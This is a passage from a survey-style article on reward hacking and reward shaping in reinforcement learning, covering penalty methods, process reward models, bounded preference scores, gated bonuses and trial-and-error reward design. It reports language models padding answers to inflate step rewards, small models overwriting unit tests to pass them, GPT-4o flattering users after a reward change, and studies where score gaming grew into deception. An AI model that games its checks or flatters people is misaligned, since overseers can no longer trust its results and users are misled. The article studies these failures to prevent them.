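The gains are relative to the base policy, and σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's visits to state-action pairs have moved from the base policy's. To calculate it, one squares the new policy's share of visits to each pair, divides by the base policy's share, adds up the results and subtracts 1.

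Suppose the base policy in the three-state example has time shares of (0.2, 0.01, 0.79). The correlation between proxy and true reward is then 0.9988. If the agent changes its time shares to (0.1, 0.9, 0), the proxy rises by 0.20 standard deviations. But the agent now spends 90 times as long in the second state, so χ² is about 80 and the subtracted term is 0.45. The formula therefore allows true reward to fall by 0.25 standard deviations, and it does fall by that amount.

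If the base policy never visited the second state, the correlation would be exactly 1 because the two rewards agree everywhere else, but this would not show whether they agree in the second state. The theorem therefore requires the new policy to keep to states and actions that the base policy sometimes visits.

Laidlaw and colleagues turn the formula into a training objective, the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ = σ̃√(1 − r²), so a weaker correlation r means a larger penalty. Developers of language models already use a similar penalty. The standard method, described in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence between the new model's answers and those of a reference model. Laidlaw and colleagues change this method in two ways.

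Comparing the states that two policies reach, as well as their actions, can reveal differences that comparing actions alone would miss. In the diabetes simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy action by action, but the patient's blood glucose gradually leaves the healthy range. The two comparisons are the same for a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, but they will probably differ for language models that act over many steps.

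They also replace KL with chi-squared, which penalises rare behaviour much more heavily. An example from *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) shows why. A model gives a safe answer with probability 1 − ε and an unsafe one with probability ε, and a learned safety score wrongly lets the unsafe answer through. If ε = 0.001 and the unsafe answer scores 0.5 instead of the correct 0, the root-mean-square error is only 0.016. But if the reward model scores the unsafe answer higher than the safe one, best-of-1,000 sampling selects it 63 per cent of the time. The KL divergence of this shift is about 3.7, while the chi-squared divergence is about 399.

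Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Environment | Proxy alone | Base policy | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
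| Blood glucose (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato-watering grid | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In all five environments, training on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy, while adding the chi-squared penalty did better, though in the pandemic simulation it recovered only a small part of the possible gain. These results use the best penalty weight for each environment, which Laidlaw and colleagues needed the true reward to identify. A designer without the true reward would have to rely on an estimate of r. The theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement, since a heavy enough penalty returns the base policy.

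The correlation r is at least easier to check than the angle θ, because a team can estimate it by having experts rate a sample of the base policy's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues' method may also be fairly insensitive to the estimate. When *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) varied the assumed correlation, the method produced nearly the same policies each time, partly because raising r from 0.3 to 0.9 only cuts the penalty weight by about half. The method therefore tolerates errors in r but gains little from a better estimate. *Robust Optimization* instead trains against the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation, and its policies changed much more with r.

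Another option is to correct the proxy as well. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this with feedback, and its theorem guarantees that the resulting best policy is no worse than the reference policy. This rules out hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, but it is a weaker guarantee than unhackability.

The problem is harder when good behaviour is also unfamiliar. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared three policies in several grid worlds: a safe one, one that hacked the proxy, and one trained on the true reward. For each of ten training runs per world, the researchers penalised policies for moving away from the safe one and looked for a penalty weight that would rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two. In many cases there was none. If the hack earns more proxy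 reward than the good policy and stays closer to the safe one, it scores higher at every weight.

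## What does reward shaping do in the training of language models?

Developers rarely train language models on a single measure. The reward is often a sum of one term that scores the finished answer and others that score its steps, format or length. The answer score is usually a proxy for the objective, and many of the other terms are shaping rewards.

### What goes into the reward

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) groups the main rewards by where the judgement comes from. A rule-based checker compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs a program against unit tests, which are small automatic checks of what the code does. A preference model predicts which of two answers a person would choose. Some developers instead ask another language model to grade the answer.

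Each of these usually gives one score to a complete answer. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. The reward is zero until the last token. Yang and colleagues also note that developers commonly set the discount factor to 1 because answers have a finite length. With this setting, discounting does not discourage long answers.

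Both main kinds of score can reward poor reasoning. Wang and colleagues point out that a checker that looks only at the final answer gives the same reward to a valid derivation and to a lucky guess with made-up steps. A preference model scores the whole answer, but it may have learned that people tend to like long, polite and neatly formatted text, and a language model can add those features more easily than it can improve its reasoning.

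Developers add further terms to the reward for several reasons. A format reward trains the model to put its answer where a program can find it. A length term limits cost or rambling, and a tool-use term encourages an agent to search for evidence instead of guessing. Developers use a diversity term to keep a model trying different approaches, and step scores to indicate roughly where a solution went wrong. Some of these terms measure things users care about, such as waiting time, while others, such as diversity, are meant mainly to help the model learn.

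### Step scores and padding

A process reward model is trained to score the intermediate steps of an answer, which requires a label for every step in the training data. People can supply the labels, which is expensive, or another language model can generate them by trying to finish the solution from each step.

Such a model can be useful for choosing between finished answers. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used theirs to pick the best of 1,024 answers to each question in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Its choices were correct 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 57.4 per cent for a majority vote and 42.4 per cent for a single answer. Training a language model to earn high step scores is harder, because reinforcement learning normally adds rewards together. If every step scores 0.8, an answer with 5 steps earns 4 and an answer with 20 steps earns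 16, so padding an answer raises the total far more than improving it does.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed this padding in practice in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using the reinforcement learning algorithm Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). A correct final answer earned 5, and a process reward model added at most 1 for each step.

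One of the resulting answers begins with short steps such as "Understand pattern", which score above 0.9, and continues with steps that contain a single word or an emoji. The later steps shown score only 0.12 to 0.20, but no step carries a penalty, and the answer's total reached 146.42. At 0.13 a step, 39 empty steps add more reward than a correct answer does.

Gao and colleagues' labelling method probably contributed. A second model tried to finish the solution eight times from each step, and they labelled the step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. If the model inserts a pointless remark into a solution that is going well, the second model can still finish the solution, so the remark counts as correct. The label records whether the solution can still reach the right answer, which is useful when choosing between solutions, but not whether the latest step made any progress.

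Neither a fixed penalty per step nor averaging the step scores stops the model from gaining reward by padding its solution. A penalty of 0.1 still leaves 0.7 for a step that scores 0.8. Averaging removes the reward for length itself, but the model can raise its average by repeating an easy step that scores 0.98. Gao and colleagues padded solutions by repeating the last sentence. With enough repetitions, the padded solution scored higher than the original under both remedies.

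### Capping, subtracting and taking the minimum

Gao and colleagues propose two changes to the step rewards. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

step reward = min(score − η, 0).

With a threshold of 0.7, a step that scores 0.8 gets a reward of 0 and a step that scores 0.13 gets −0.57. Steps above the threshold no longer add to the total, so the model can raise it only by reducing penalties.

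Delta rewards each step with its score from the process reward model minus the next step's score, except for the last two steps. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets no process reward because the correctness reward covers it. If the first four of five steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, the five rewards are 0.1, 0.2, −0.1, 0.7 and 0, whatever the last step scores. These add up to 0.9, the first step's score, because the intermediate scores cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping.

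The guarantee is weaker than for a potential, however, because Delta's total depends on the first step, which the model writes, as well as on the prompt. With the weights that Gao and colleagues used, raising the first step's score from 0.5 to 1 adds as much expected reward as raising the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points. A model could therefore give up some accuracy to write a more impressive first step. Delta limits the size of that trade, but simply summing the step scores does not.

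Cheng and colleagues start from a mismatch between two uses of the same scores. Developers who choose between finished answers often rate each one by its lowest-scoring step, because a single false step can ruin a proof, but they train on the sum. Cheng and colleagues train on the minimum as well. For an answer with n steps, the credit for step t is

the lowest score from step t to step n, if the worst step is still to come or is step t itself;
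0, if the worst step has already happened.

Steps before the mistake share the blame for it, and steps after it get no credit or blame. This requires only a small change to the training program. Each score r is multiplied by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), where the weights add up to 1 and T is a setting called the temperature. As T approaches zero, the weight on the worst step approaches 1, so the sum of the weighted scores approaches the lowest score. At higher temperatures, the sum is an average that gives more weight to low scores.

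The table compares the schemes on three invented answers. The first has 5 steps that score 0.8, the second has 20 such steps, and the third has 5 such steps followed by 15 empty ones that score 0.13. The threshold for Clip is 0.7.

| Scheme | 5 good steps | 20 good steps | 5 good and 15 empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.00 | 16.00 | 5.95 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Clip | 0 | 0 | −8.55 |
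| Delta | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.13 |

Only the sum favours the padded answers in these examples. Delta gives the third answer the same total as the first, so the padding neither raises nor lowers the total. The empty steps still have low returns in training, because the return from any step before the last is that step's own score plus the correctness reward.

### What the repairs achieved

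Gao and colleagues tested their changes on MATH. The figures below are for greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.90 |
| Correct answer only | 30.58 |
| Correct answer and summed step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.16 |
| Correct answer and Clip | 30.30 |
| Correct answer and Delta | 30.68 |
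| Correct answer and both | 31.44 |

Summing the step scores cut the model's accuracy to less than half its level before training. The repairs prevented that loss, but the best of them beat the plain correctness reward by only 0.86 percentage points. Gao and colleagues report one figure for each method with no margin of error, so the gain could be chance. Nearly all their comparisons across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters showed gains over the plain reward, so chance is less likely to explain them all. Still, the experiment is much stronger evidence that summing step scores is harmful than that step scores are useful once a checker is available.

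Cheng and colleagues report a larger benefit, mainly in speed. They trained three models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Using step scores alone with minimum-based credit, they got results comparable to those from training with a final-answer checker, in about 30 per cent of the training steps. Training collapsed almost at once when they summed the credit instead. Their best model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with step scores for all questions and a checker for a tenth of them, averaged 53.3 per cent over five mathematics benchmarks.

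One of their examples shows how summing can mislead a model even without obvious padding. The answer opens with three steps of thinking about the problem, followed by six steps of attempted solution that contain errors. The process reward model correctly gives the errors negative scores. Summed credit makes the opening steps more likely and the faulty solution steps less likely, so models learned to think about the problem without solving it. Minimum-based credit makes every step in this answer less likely, with the largest reduction at the first error.

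Scoring an answer by its lowest step score also creates a bias towards short answers. If each step independently has a 10 per cent chance of a low score, an answer with 5 steps has a 41 per cent chance of containing at least one low score, and an answer with 20 steps has an 88 per cent chance. Cheng and colleagues saw models shrink their answers to one step or none, and had to adjust the training further to prevent this. They also traced some sudden collapses to long, repetitive answers that the final-answer checker had marked correct. A few such answers could ruin a model within five updates, so a checker doesn't fully prevent padding either.

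Cheng and colleagues recount that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts when it described its R1 model in 2025. Later work has kept trying to use them. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) covers Clip and Delta, along with methods that correct step scores using local averages or a trained estimate of their length bias. Other developers limit length directly by setting a target length that changes during training and giving no reward to longer answers.

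### Rewarding progress

A step score could instead measure how much the step helped. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, define progress as the change in the chance of eventually reaching a correct answer:

progress of a step = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it.

They measure both chances by having a separate model, called a prover, try to finish the solution. Suppose the prover succeeds 30 per cent of the time from the question alone. It succeeds 50 per cent of the time after a useful first step, still 50 per cent after a pointless remark, and 90 per cent after a key insight. The three steps earn 0.2, 0 and 0.4. The remark earns nothing because it did not raise the prover's chance of success, although the labelling rule that Gao and colleagues used would have counted it as correct.

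The choice of prover affects how informative the reward is. If a prover solves the question from any starting point, or never solves it, its success rate is the same before and after a good step. The prover has to be strong enough to make use of a good step, but not so strong that it succeeds just as often without one.

With exact chances, this is potential-based shaping, and the potential is the prover's chance of success. A finished answer is either right or wrong, so its chance is 1 or 0, and the progress rewards for the whole answer add up to

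correctness of the final answer − chance of success from the question alone.

The second term depends only on the question, so the best policy stays the same. But a practical system has to estimate the chances, often with a trained model. If it estimates each change separately, the errors may not cancel. For example, if a pointless remark mistakenly receives a reward of 0.01, repeating it a hundred times brings the total to 1.

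### Bounding a preference score

Preference models have a related problem, since their raw scores have no natural upper limit. A model that finds an answer with an extreme score may receive a large reward for exploiting the preference model's error. Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, pass the score through a function that levels off:

reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(score − reference score)).

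The reference score is the score of another answer to the same prompt. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, the aim is for the model to learn quickly at first and then settle gradually.

| Score above the reference | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.881 |
| 4 | 0.982 |
| 8 | 0.9997 |

Raising an answer's score from level with the reference answer's to 2 points above it increases the reward by 0.38, while raising it from 4 points above to 8 adds less than 0.02. Unlike the raw score, the reward is also the predicted probability that a person would prefer the answer to the reference, because developers usually train preference models on the assumption that this same formula gives the probability that a person prefers one answer to another.

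Bounding the reward affects how much risk is worthwhile. Suppose one policy always scores 1.5 above the reference, while another scores 8 above it half the time and 4 below it half the time. The erratic policy has the higher average raw score, 2 against 1.5, but under the bounded reward it averages about 0.51, while the steady policy gets 0.82.

However, bounding the reward doesn't change how answers rank. If the preference model gives its highest score to a flattering falsehood, that answer still gets the highest reward, and a strong enough optimiser will still push the model towards it. The effect of bounding also depends on the training algorithm. In a group of two, GRPO turns rewards of 0.982 and 0.9997 into advantages of −1 and +1, just as it would raw scores of 4 and 8, because dividing by the standard deviation undoes the compression.

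### Paying extra terms only for correct answers

A designer can also make the added terms depend on success. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DIVER, a method that encourages a model to try different ways of solving a problem. It compares each answer with others to the same question. One measure is how little the wording overlaps, and another is the share of an answer's formulas that appear in none of the other answers. Only a correct answer earns the diversity bonus, which has an upper limit and a weight that falls during training.

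Hu and colleagues compared giving the bonus only for correct answers with three alternatives. When they gave it for all answers, or only for wrong ones, answers became extremely long, because a long answer has more room to be different, and accuracy fell sharply. Giving it for all answers with a length penalty controlled the length, but accuracy was still poor. With the bonus for correct answers only, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged up to 43.1 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7 per cent for a version of GRPO without the bonus. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, it reached 58.8 per cent, compared with 55.2.

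Their theoretical argument is less convincing. They present the bonus as potential-based and conclude that it preserves the best policy. But in their derivation, the potential at the end of the answer is the diversity of the finished text, and they leave it in the total. That breaks Grześ's rule that the potential must be zero at the end of a run, so the model can raise the total by writing something unusual. Accuracy fell when every answer could earn the bonus, as one would expect without the guarantee. The method therefore relies on restricting the bonus to correct answers, rather than on the theorem, to protect accuracy.

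Even that condition doesn't guarantee the most accurate policy. Let p be the chance of a correct answer, d its diversity and λ the weight of the bonus. The expected reward is

p × (1 + λd).

With a bonus weight of λ = 0.1, a policy that is right 90 per cent of the time with a diversity of 0.2 earns 0.918, while one that is right 85 per cent of the time with a diversity of 0.9 earns 0.927. A wrong answer never earns the bonus, but the model can still gain by accepting slightly more errors in exchange for more diverse correct answers. Keeping λ small and reducing it over time limits this effect.

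*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training runs on one or a few processors, describes a gate of the same type for an agent that answers questions with a search tool. The first reward simply added F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how far the answer's words overlap with the reference answer, to a bonus for using the retrieved text, and subtracted penalties for excessive searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50, while the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from about 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. The run collapsed around step 1,302. Verma suspected the limit on answer length and doubled it, but training collapsed again.

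The new reward multiplied the extra terms, A, by a gate that opens as the answer improves:

reward = F1 + g × A, where g = F1 / (1 + e^−F1).

The gate is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.311 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.731 when F1 is 1. A wrong answer that shares no words with the reference now gets no reward, even if it is well sourced. Verma reports that the agent stopped collecting the extra terms in ways that made its answers worse, and that a comparison run without the gate did worse.

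These training algorithms don't differentiate the reward, so they don't need a smooth gate to keep it differentiable, as Verma argues they do. A better argument for a smooth gate is that F1 gives partly correct answers some credit, so the gate opens slightly before the agent has fully succeeded. The formula also switches off the penalties, so an agent that gets no word of the answer right receives zero whether it searched once or twenty times. Verma's later advice fixes this by always applying penalties for unsafe actions, loops and invalid commands, and gating only the terms for efficiency and style.

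### When there are no correct answers

A gated term adds nothing to the reward when every answer fails, so the sparse-reward problem returns. A gate protects the objective best when the model already succeeds fairly often, but such a model needs shaping less.

Verma's coding agent is an extreme example of this difficulty. The agent, a language model with 14 billion parameters, had to repair real bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from software projects. It could run commands and edit files, and at first it earned a reward only if its repair passed the tests, which almost never happened. Within 30 training steps, the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell from 0.42 to 0.03. Its outputs shrank to about four tokens, too short for any repair.

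Verma stabilised the training over five more versions. The fourth version of the agent introduced partial credit, with reward terms for output length, running commands and producing a change to the code. Different failures now received different rewards, which gave the model something to learn from, and the reward signal was stable for the first time. The sixth version ran for 146 steps without collapsing. But only about 5 per cent of attempts passed any test, and the agent could fix no more bugs than before.

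Verma concludes that the partial credit rewarded activity rather than repair. The criticism is sound, because an agent can run commands and change files without finding the fault, and none of the partial credit depends on whether an edit helps. The evidence that the agent learned to exploit this credit is weaker. Reward hacking requires a gain in the specified reward, but the agent's average reward fell slightly, from about 0.196 at step 16 to 0.181 at step 146. These figures are better evidence that the agent failed to learn than that it learned to exploit the reward.

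It is also hard to tell what stabilised the run. Verma recommends changing one thing per version, but the version that introduced partial credit also changed how the algorithm averages over tokens, and the last version changed the learning rate, exploration settings and number of turns. The training set had only about 280 bugs. Verma also suspects the model was too weak for the task, in which case a better reward might not have helped much.

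These are one author's small runs, and Verma acknowledges their limits. Some comparisons for the search agent ran out of memory or never finished. Two evaluations of its best version, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8 and 23.1 per cent, and Verma hasn't explained the difference. The account is more useful for understanding how the rewards failed than for estimating the size of any effect.

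Verma suggests giving partial credit for progress that a program can confirm. For example, an agent that fills in a web form would earn a reward when the right values are in the fields, not whenever it clicks on one. This ties the reward more closely to the outcome, but someone has to write a test for each stage. Partial success is much harder to define for bug repair.

Another option is distillation, in which a stronger model supplies the detailed feedback. The weaker model writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the stronger model's. The weaker model gets feedback on every token even if the whole answer fails, and there is no separate scoring model for it to exploit. However, it will also copy the stronger model's mistakes. Verma recommends distillation for coding but tested it only on school mathematics, where the two models were already close and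 the gain was too small to be statistically significant.

### A faulty term in a released product

The examples so far come from experiments, but *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a reward term that contributed to unwanted behaviour in a product. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It began to withdraw the update within days.

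User ratings measure something that matters, so this was a measurement error more than a shaping error. People may well give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. The case also shows that a new reward term can do harm by reducing the relative weight of the old ones, even if those stay the same. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so its account doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

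### Does hacking spread?

Reward hacking is more serious if learning to exploit one reward also makes a model behave worse in other ways. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which hacking strategies carried over to new prompts and evaluations. In some of these studies, gaming a score escalated into deceptive behaviour that persisted after training. Wang and colleagues suggest a mechanism in which a model that is repeatedly rewarded for exploiting a gap between the task and its evaluation may learn to treat satisfying the evaluator as a separate goal, a lesson that applies to any task with an evaluator.

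The evidence shows that such spread can happen, but not how often ordinary shaping errors cause it. Several studies deliberately gave models an opportunity to hack, which makes the behaviour easier to study and probably more frequent. A model that rewrites its own tests has also learned something rather different from one that adds a few unnecessary steps to a proof, so findings about the first may not apply to the second.

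Wu and Tang studied the conditions that lead to hacking by training two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and passing every test earned 3 more. The models could also overwrite the test program, although nobody told them to. For about the first ten steps, they often tried this and failed because their code couldn't pass the new tests they wrote. They then began solving the problems properly. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, replacing them with lines that only printed a message, and this soon became their dominant behavior. The same pattern appeared in all five repetitions for each model.

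The models seem to have returned to hacking because they earned too little reward from honest solutions. With easier problems, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them and never returned to hacking, but the smaller model, which solved fewer, still did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, both models returned to hacking sooner, and sooner still under a stricter limit. This is another drawback of rewarding only success. If a model rarely solves problems honestly and the checker has a loophole, exploiting the loophole may be the only way it can earn reward.

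They also examined the models' internal activity to see what hacking had in common with other behaviour. Using pairs of everyday sentences unrelated to programming, they found a direction in each model's activity that separated taking a shortcut from doing something properly. Answers that rewrote the tests scored much higher along this direction than honest answers. When one answer of each kind is picked at random, the hacking answer scores higher about 97 per cent of the time. A similar direction for deception was less strongly and less consistently associated with hacking.

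The models appear to represent test rewriting as a kind of shortcut, so the behavior could plausibly spread to some other shortcuts. Its link to deception is weaker, so a small model that games its tests is not necessarily trying to mislead anyone. Neither result measures how the models behave outside programming, and much larger models may differ.

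## What happens when rewards are tuned by trial and error?

Verma went through six versions of the coding agent's reward, each time changing it in response to what had gone wrong in the last run. Most designers work this way. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), asked 24 experts how they had designed their most recent reward function, and 92 per cent said they had used trial and error. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues for the survey of driving research also reported using trial and error.

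A designer who wants a car to drive to the station might start by guessing a reward of 100 for arriving, −50 for a collision and 0.1 for each step in the lane centre. The designer trains an agent on this reward, perhaps overnight, and watches a few drives. If the car crawls, the designer adds a penalty for low speed and trains again. If the car then brakes too late, the designer raises the collision penalty. After several rounds the car drives acceptably, and the designer keeps the last set of numbers.

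The designer judges the reward only by the policy it produces, which also depends on the learning algorithm, its settings, the length of training and the roads in the simulator. If the driving improves after the designer changes the reward weights, the new weights may describe a good trip better, or they may just suit this algorithm.

### Fitting the reward to the wrong things

Knox and colleagues warn that tuning a reward by trial and error can overfit it, much as a statistical model can fit the quirks of its training data. The reward then works in the setting where it was tuned but may fail elsewhere. If a team tunes a reward with one algorithm, using that reward to compare the algorithm with a rival is unfair to the rival. Booth and colleagues add that the same bias affects experiments that remove part of an algorithm to see whether it matters. Performance may drop only because the team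 tuned the reward with that part in place.

A reward can also suit only one length of training. Designers tend to keep runs short while they are changing the reward, and Knox and colleagues suspect that the final agent usually trains for longer than any agent the designer watched. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the best choice of reward depends on the stage of training. They copied a partly trained controller for a simulated robot arm, trained each copy briefly on a different reward, and compared the copies' success at the task. Early in training, the ranking was unstable or favoured a dense reward. Later, a reward closer to the task ranked first. Agents that began on the dense reward and then switched had a mean final success of 0.163, against 0.022 for agents trained on the task reward throughout. Each method had only eight runs, whose results varied widely,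 and doubling the time before the switch cut mean success to 0.089. Still, a designer who used short runs to choose between these rewards could easily have kept the wrong one.

The result of trial and error also depends on which situations the designer watches. A bonus for staying in the centre of the lane looks harmless if no cyclist wobbles into the car's path during the test drives.

After tuning a reward by trial and error, the designer may no longer know what its numbers mean. A collision penalty of 50 could be a judgement about how bad collisions are, or it could be the largest penalty that didn't make the car stay still. Knox and colleagues object on principle that nobody should adjust the statement of a problem to help one proposed solution. There is also a practical problem. The return adds both kinds of number together, so the team can no longer use it to measure how well the agent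 does the task.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues studied the loop in a modified version of Singh and colleagues' grid, where the animal can't eat while thirsty and the objective is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. Each run lasts 200 steps, and at every step the animal has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

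Before involving any people, they trained agents on 5,196 such rewards under different settings and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. They then did the same with 107 rewards written by experts, using four common algorithms (Q-learning, PPO, A2C and DDQN). Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite rankings to 0 for unrelated ones and 1 for identical ones.

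| Settings compared | Rewards ranked | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

How well a reward worked under one setting therefore barely predicted how well it would work under another. Noise probably explains part of this, since each average came from ten runs and many of the rewards must perform about equally well. But the differences remained when the researchers repeated some of the most extreme cases with 1,000 runs. With one reward, agents stayed fed for about 87,000 to 102,000 of 400,000 training steps at a discount factor of 0.8, but for only 5,000 to 20,000 at 0.99.

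The human study had 30 participants from four US research universities: a postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents. Each received $40, plus a $10 bonus for a top-ten agent. The first 12 struggled with a grid of 36 squares, so the researchers gave the other 18 a grid of 16.

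On average, participants tried 4.1 different rewards. All but one used a shaped reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the objective itself. Sixteen of the 30 final rewards (53 per cent) failed to encode the task, meaning that for at least one placement of food and water, the best policy under the reward did worse than the best policy under the objective. This test compares only the best policies, so it doesn't measure how often the rewards ranked other behaviours wrongly.

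Whether a reward was valid often depended on the distance between the food and water. When they were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the rewards were valid, but when they were as far apart as possible, only 47 per cent were. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and −0.05 for being both. An animal that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns up to 0.5 a step and never eats. If it goes for food and turns back whenever it gets thirsty, it earns roughly 0.65 a step with food three steps away. With food nine steps away, it earns only about 0.4 because it spends more of its time walking, so the best policy is to stay at the water.

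Booth and colleagues trace such errors mainly to how experts chose the numbers. Most (83 per cent) judged how good each state was by itself, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time. The participant with the faulty reward above did mention this, and even warned aloud that an animal might prefer to collect reward at the water.

The study also found that 15 of 22 participants (68 per cent) had overfitted their rewards. The 22 had each tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy placements. The researchers retrained agents on all of each participant's rewards with three standard algorithms. They counted a participant as overfitting if, with any of the three, an earlier reward led to over 20,000 more fed steps than the final one. That threshold is fairly low, at 2 per cent of the million steps in a training run, and with several comparisons per person,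 some participants could have met it by chance. Some gaps were much larger, though. One participant abandoned a reward that kept a DDQN agent fed for 138,092 steps and submitted one that kept it fed for 1,031.

These results come from participants, mostly students, who worked for an hour on one small world, so the percentages may not carry over to an experienced team with months to work. In some ways the participants' task was easier than designing a reward for driving, because they knew the objective exactly and had only four numbers to choose.

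### Handing the loop to a language model

Computers can run the loop faster than people. Earlier researchers automated the search for good rewards in several ways, but the present line of work with language models largely begins with Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*. They gave GPT-4 a short description of a task and the source code of the simulator, and asked it to write reward functions as computer programs. One round works as follows:

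1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions.
2. A reinforcement learning program trains a policy on each one that runs.
3. A fitness function, such as the rate of successful attempts, scores the policies.
4. The system keeps the best reward and gives GPT-4 a summary of how each of its terms, and the fitness, changed during training.
5. GPT-4 uses the summary to write the next 16.

Eureka tries up to 80 rewards over five rounds, and the researchers ran the whole search five times per environment. A fitness score shows only that a reward failed, but the summary can also show that one term stayed flat throughout training, so GPT-4 can rescale or replace it. The fitness function is the designer's score in the optimal reward problem, so Eureka at least keeps the statement of the task separate from the training reward.

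Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by the tasks' designers on 24 of 29 simulated tasks, or 83 per cent. Ma and colleagues trained on both sets of rewards with PPO settings tuned for the human ones, which makes the comparison more convincing. However, Eureka selected its rewards using the same algorithm and fitness function that the researchers later used to evaluate them. The result is good evidence that a language model can search for rewards well, but it doesn't show whether those rewards would work with another learning algorithm.

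Later systems changed parts of the loop. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, REvolve keeps several populations of rewards instead of only the best one, and RF-Agent searches a tree of past attempts. CARD checks that a new reward ranks stored successes above failures before training with it. RDA has no access to the fitness score and instead uses a vision model to judge frames from each run.

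### Which refinements help?

The papers behind these systems used different tasks, language models and training programs, so their results are hard to compare. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View* introduced BIRD, a benchmark that puts 14 published methods into one program. The paper compares six of them on 21 robot and control tasks. Five of the six trained 40 policies per search, while CARD trained four. REvolve did best overall, though RDA beat it on humanoid robots. None of the others consistently beat the rest.

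They also tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- showing the language model the last four turns of the exchange
- summarising the feedback it receives
- using task success as the score
- evaluating the saved policy that earned the most under its own reward, instead of the last one.

With 30 tests, one of these could well be a false positive, and nine tasks are too few to show that the other 26 choices are useless. But many of those choices had looked sensible to the people who proposed them, including BIRD's developers. Adding a few simple choices to RDA then produced a method that beat all six when it could pick winners using the reference reward, which is supplied with each environment.

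Repeated revision brought diminishing returns, probably because the language model mostly adjusted weights. It also didn't bring the rewards closer to the reference reward, which the language model never saw. On ten simple manipulation tasks, the researchers tracked this distance for four methods over five rounds, using a measure that ignores potential-based shaping. The distance fell significantly in one of the 40 method-task combinations and rose significantly in ten. Reference rewards also contain shaping, so moving away from them is not necessarily a mistake. But the results suggest that a search can improve the trained policy without producing a better statement of the task.

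### High scores and strange behaviour

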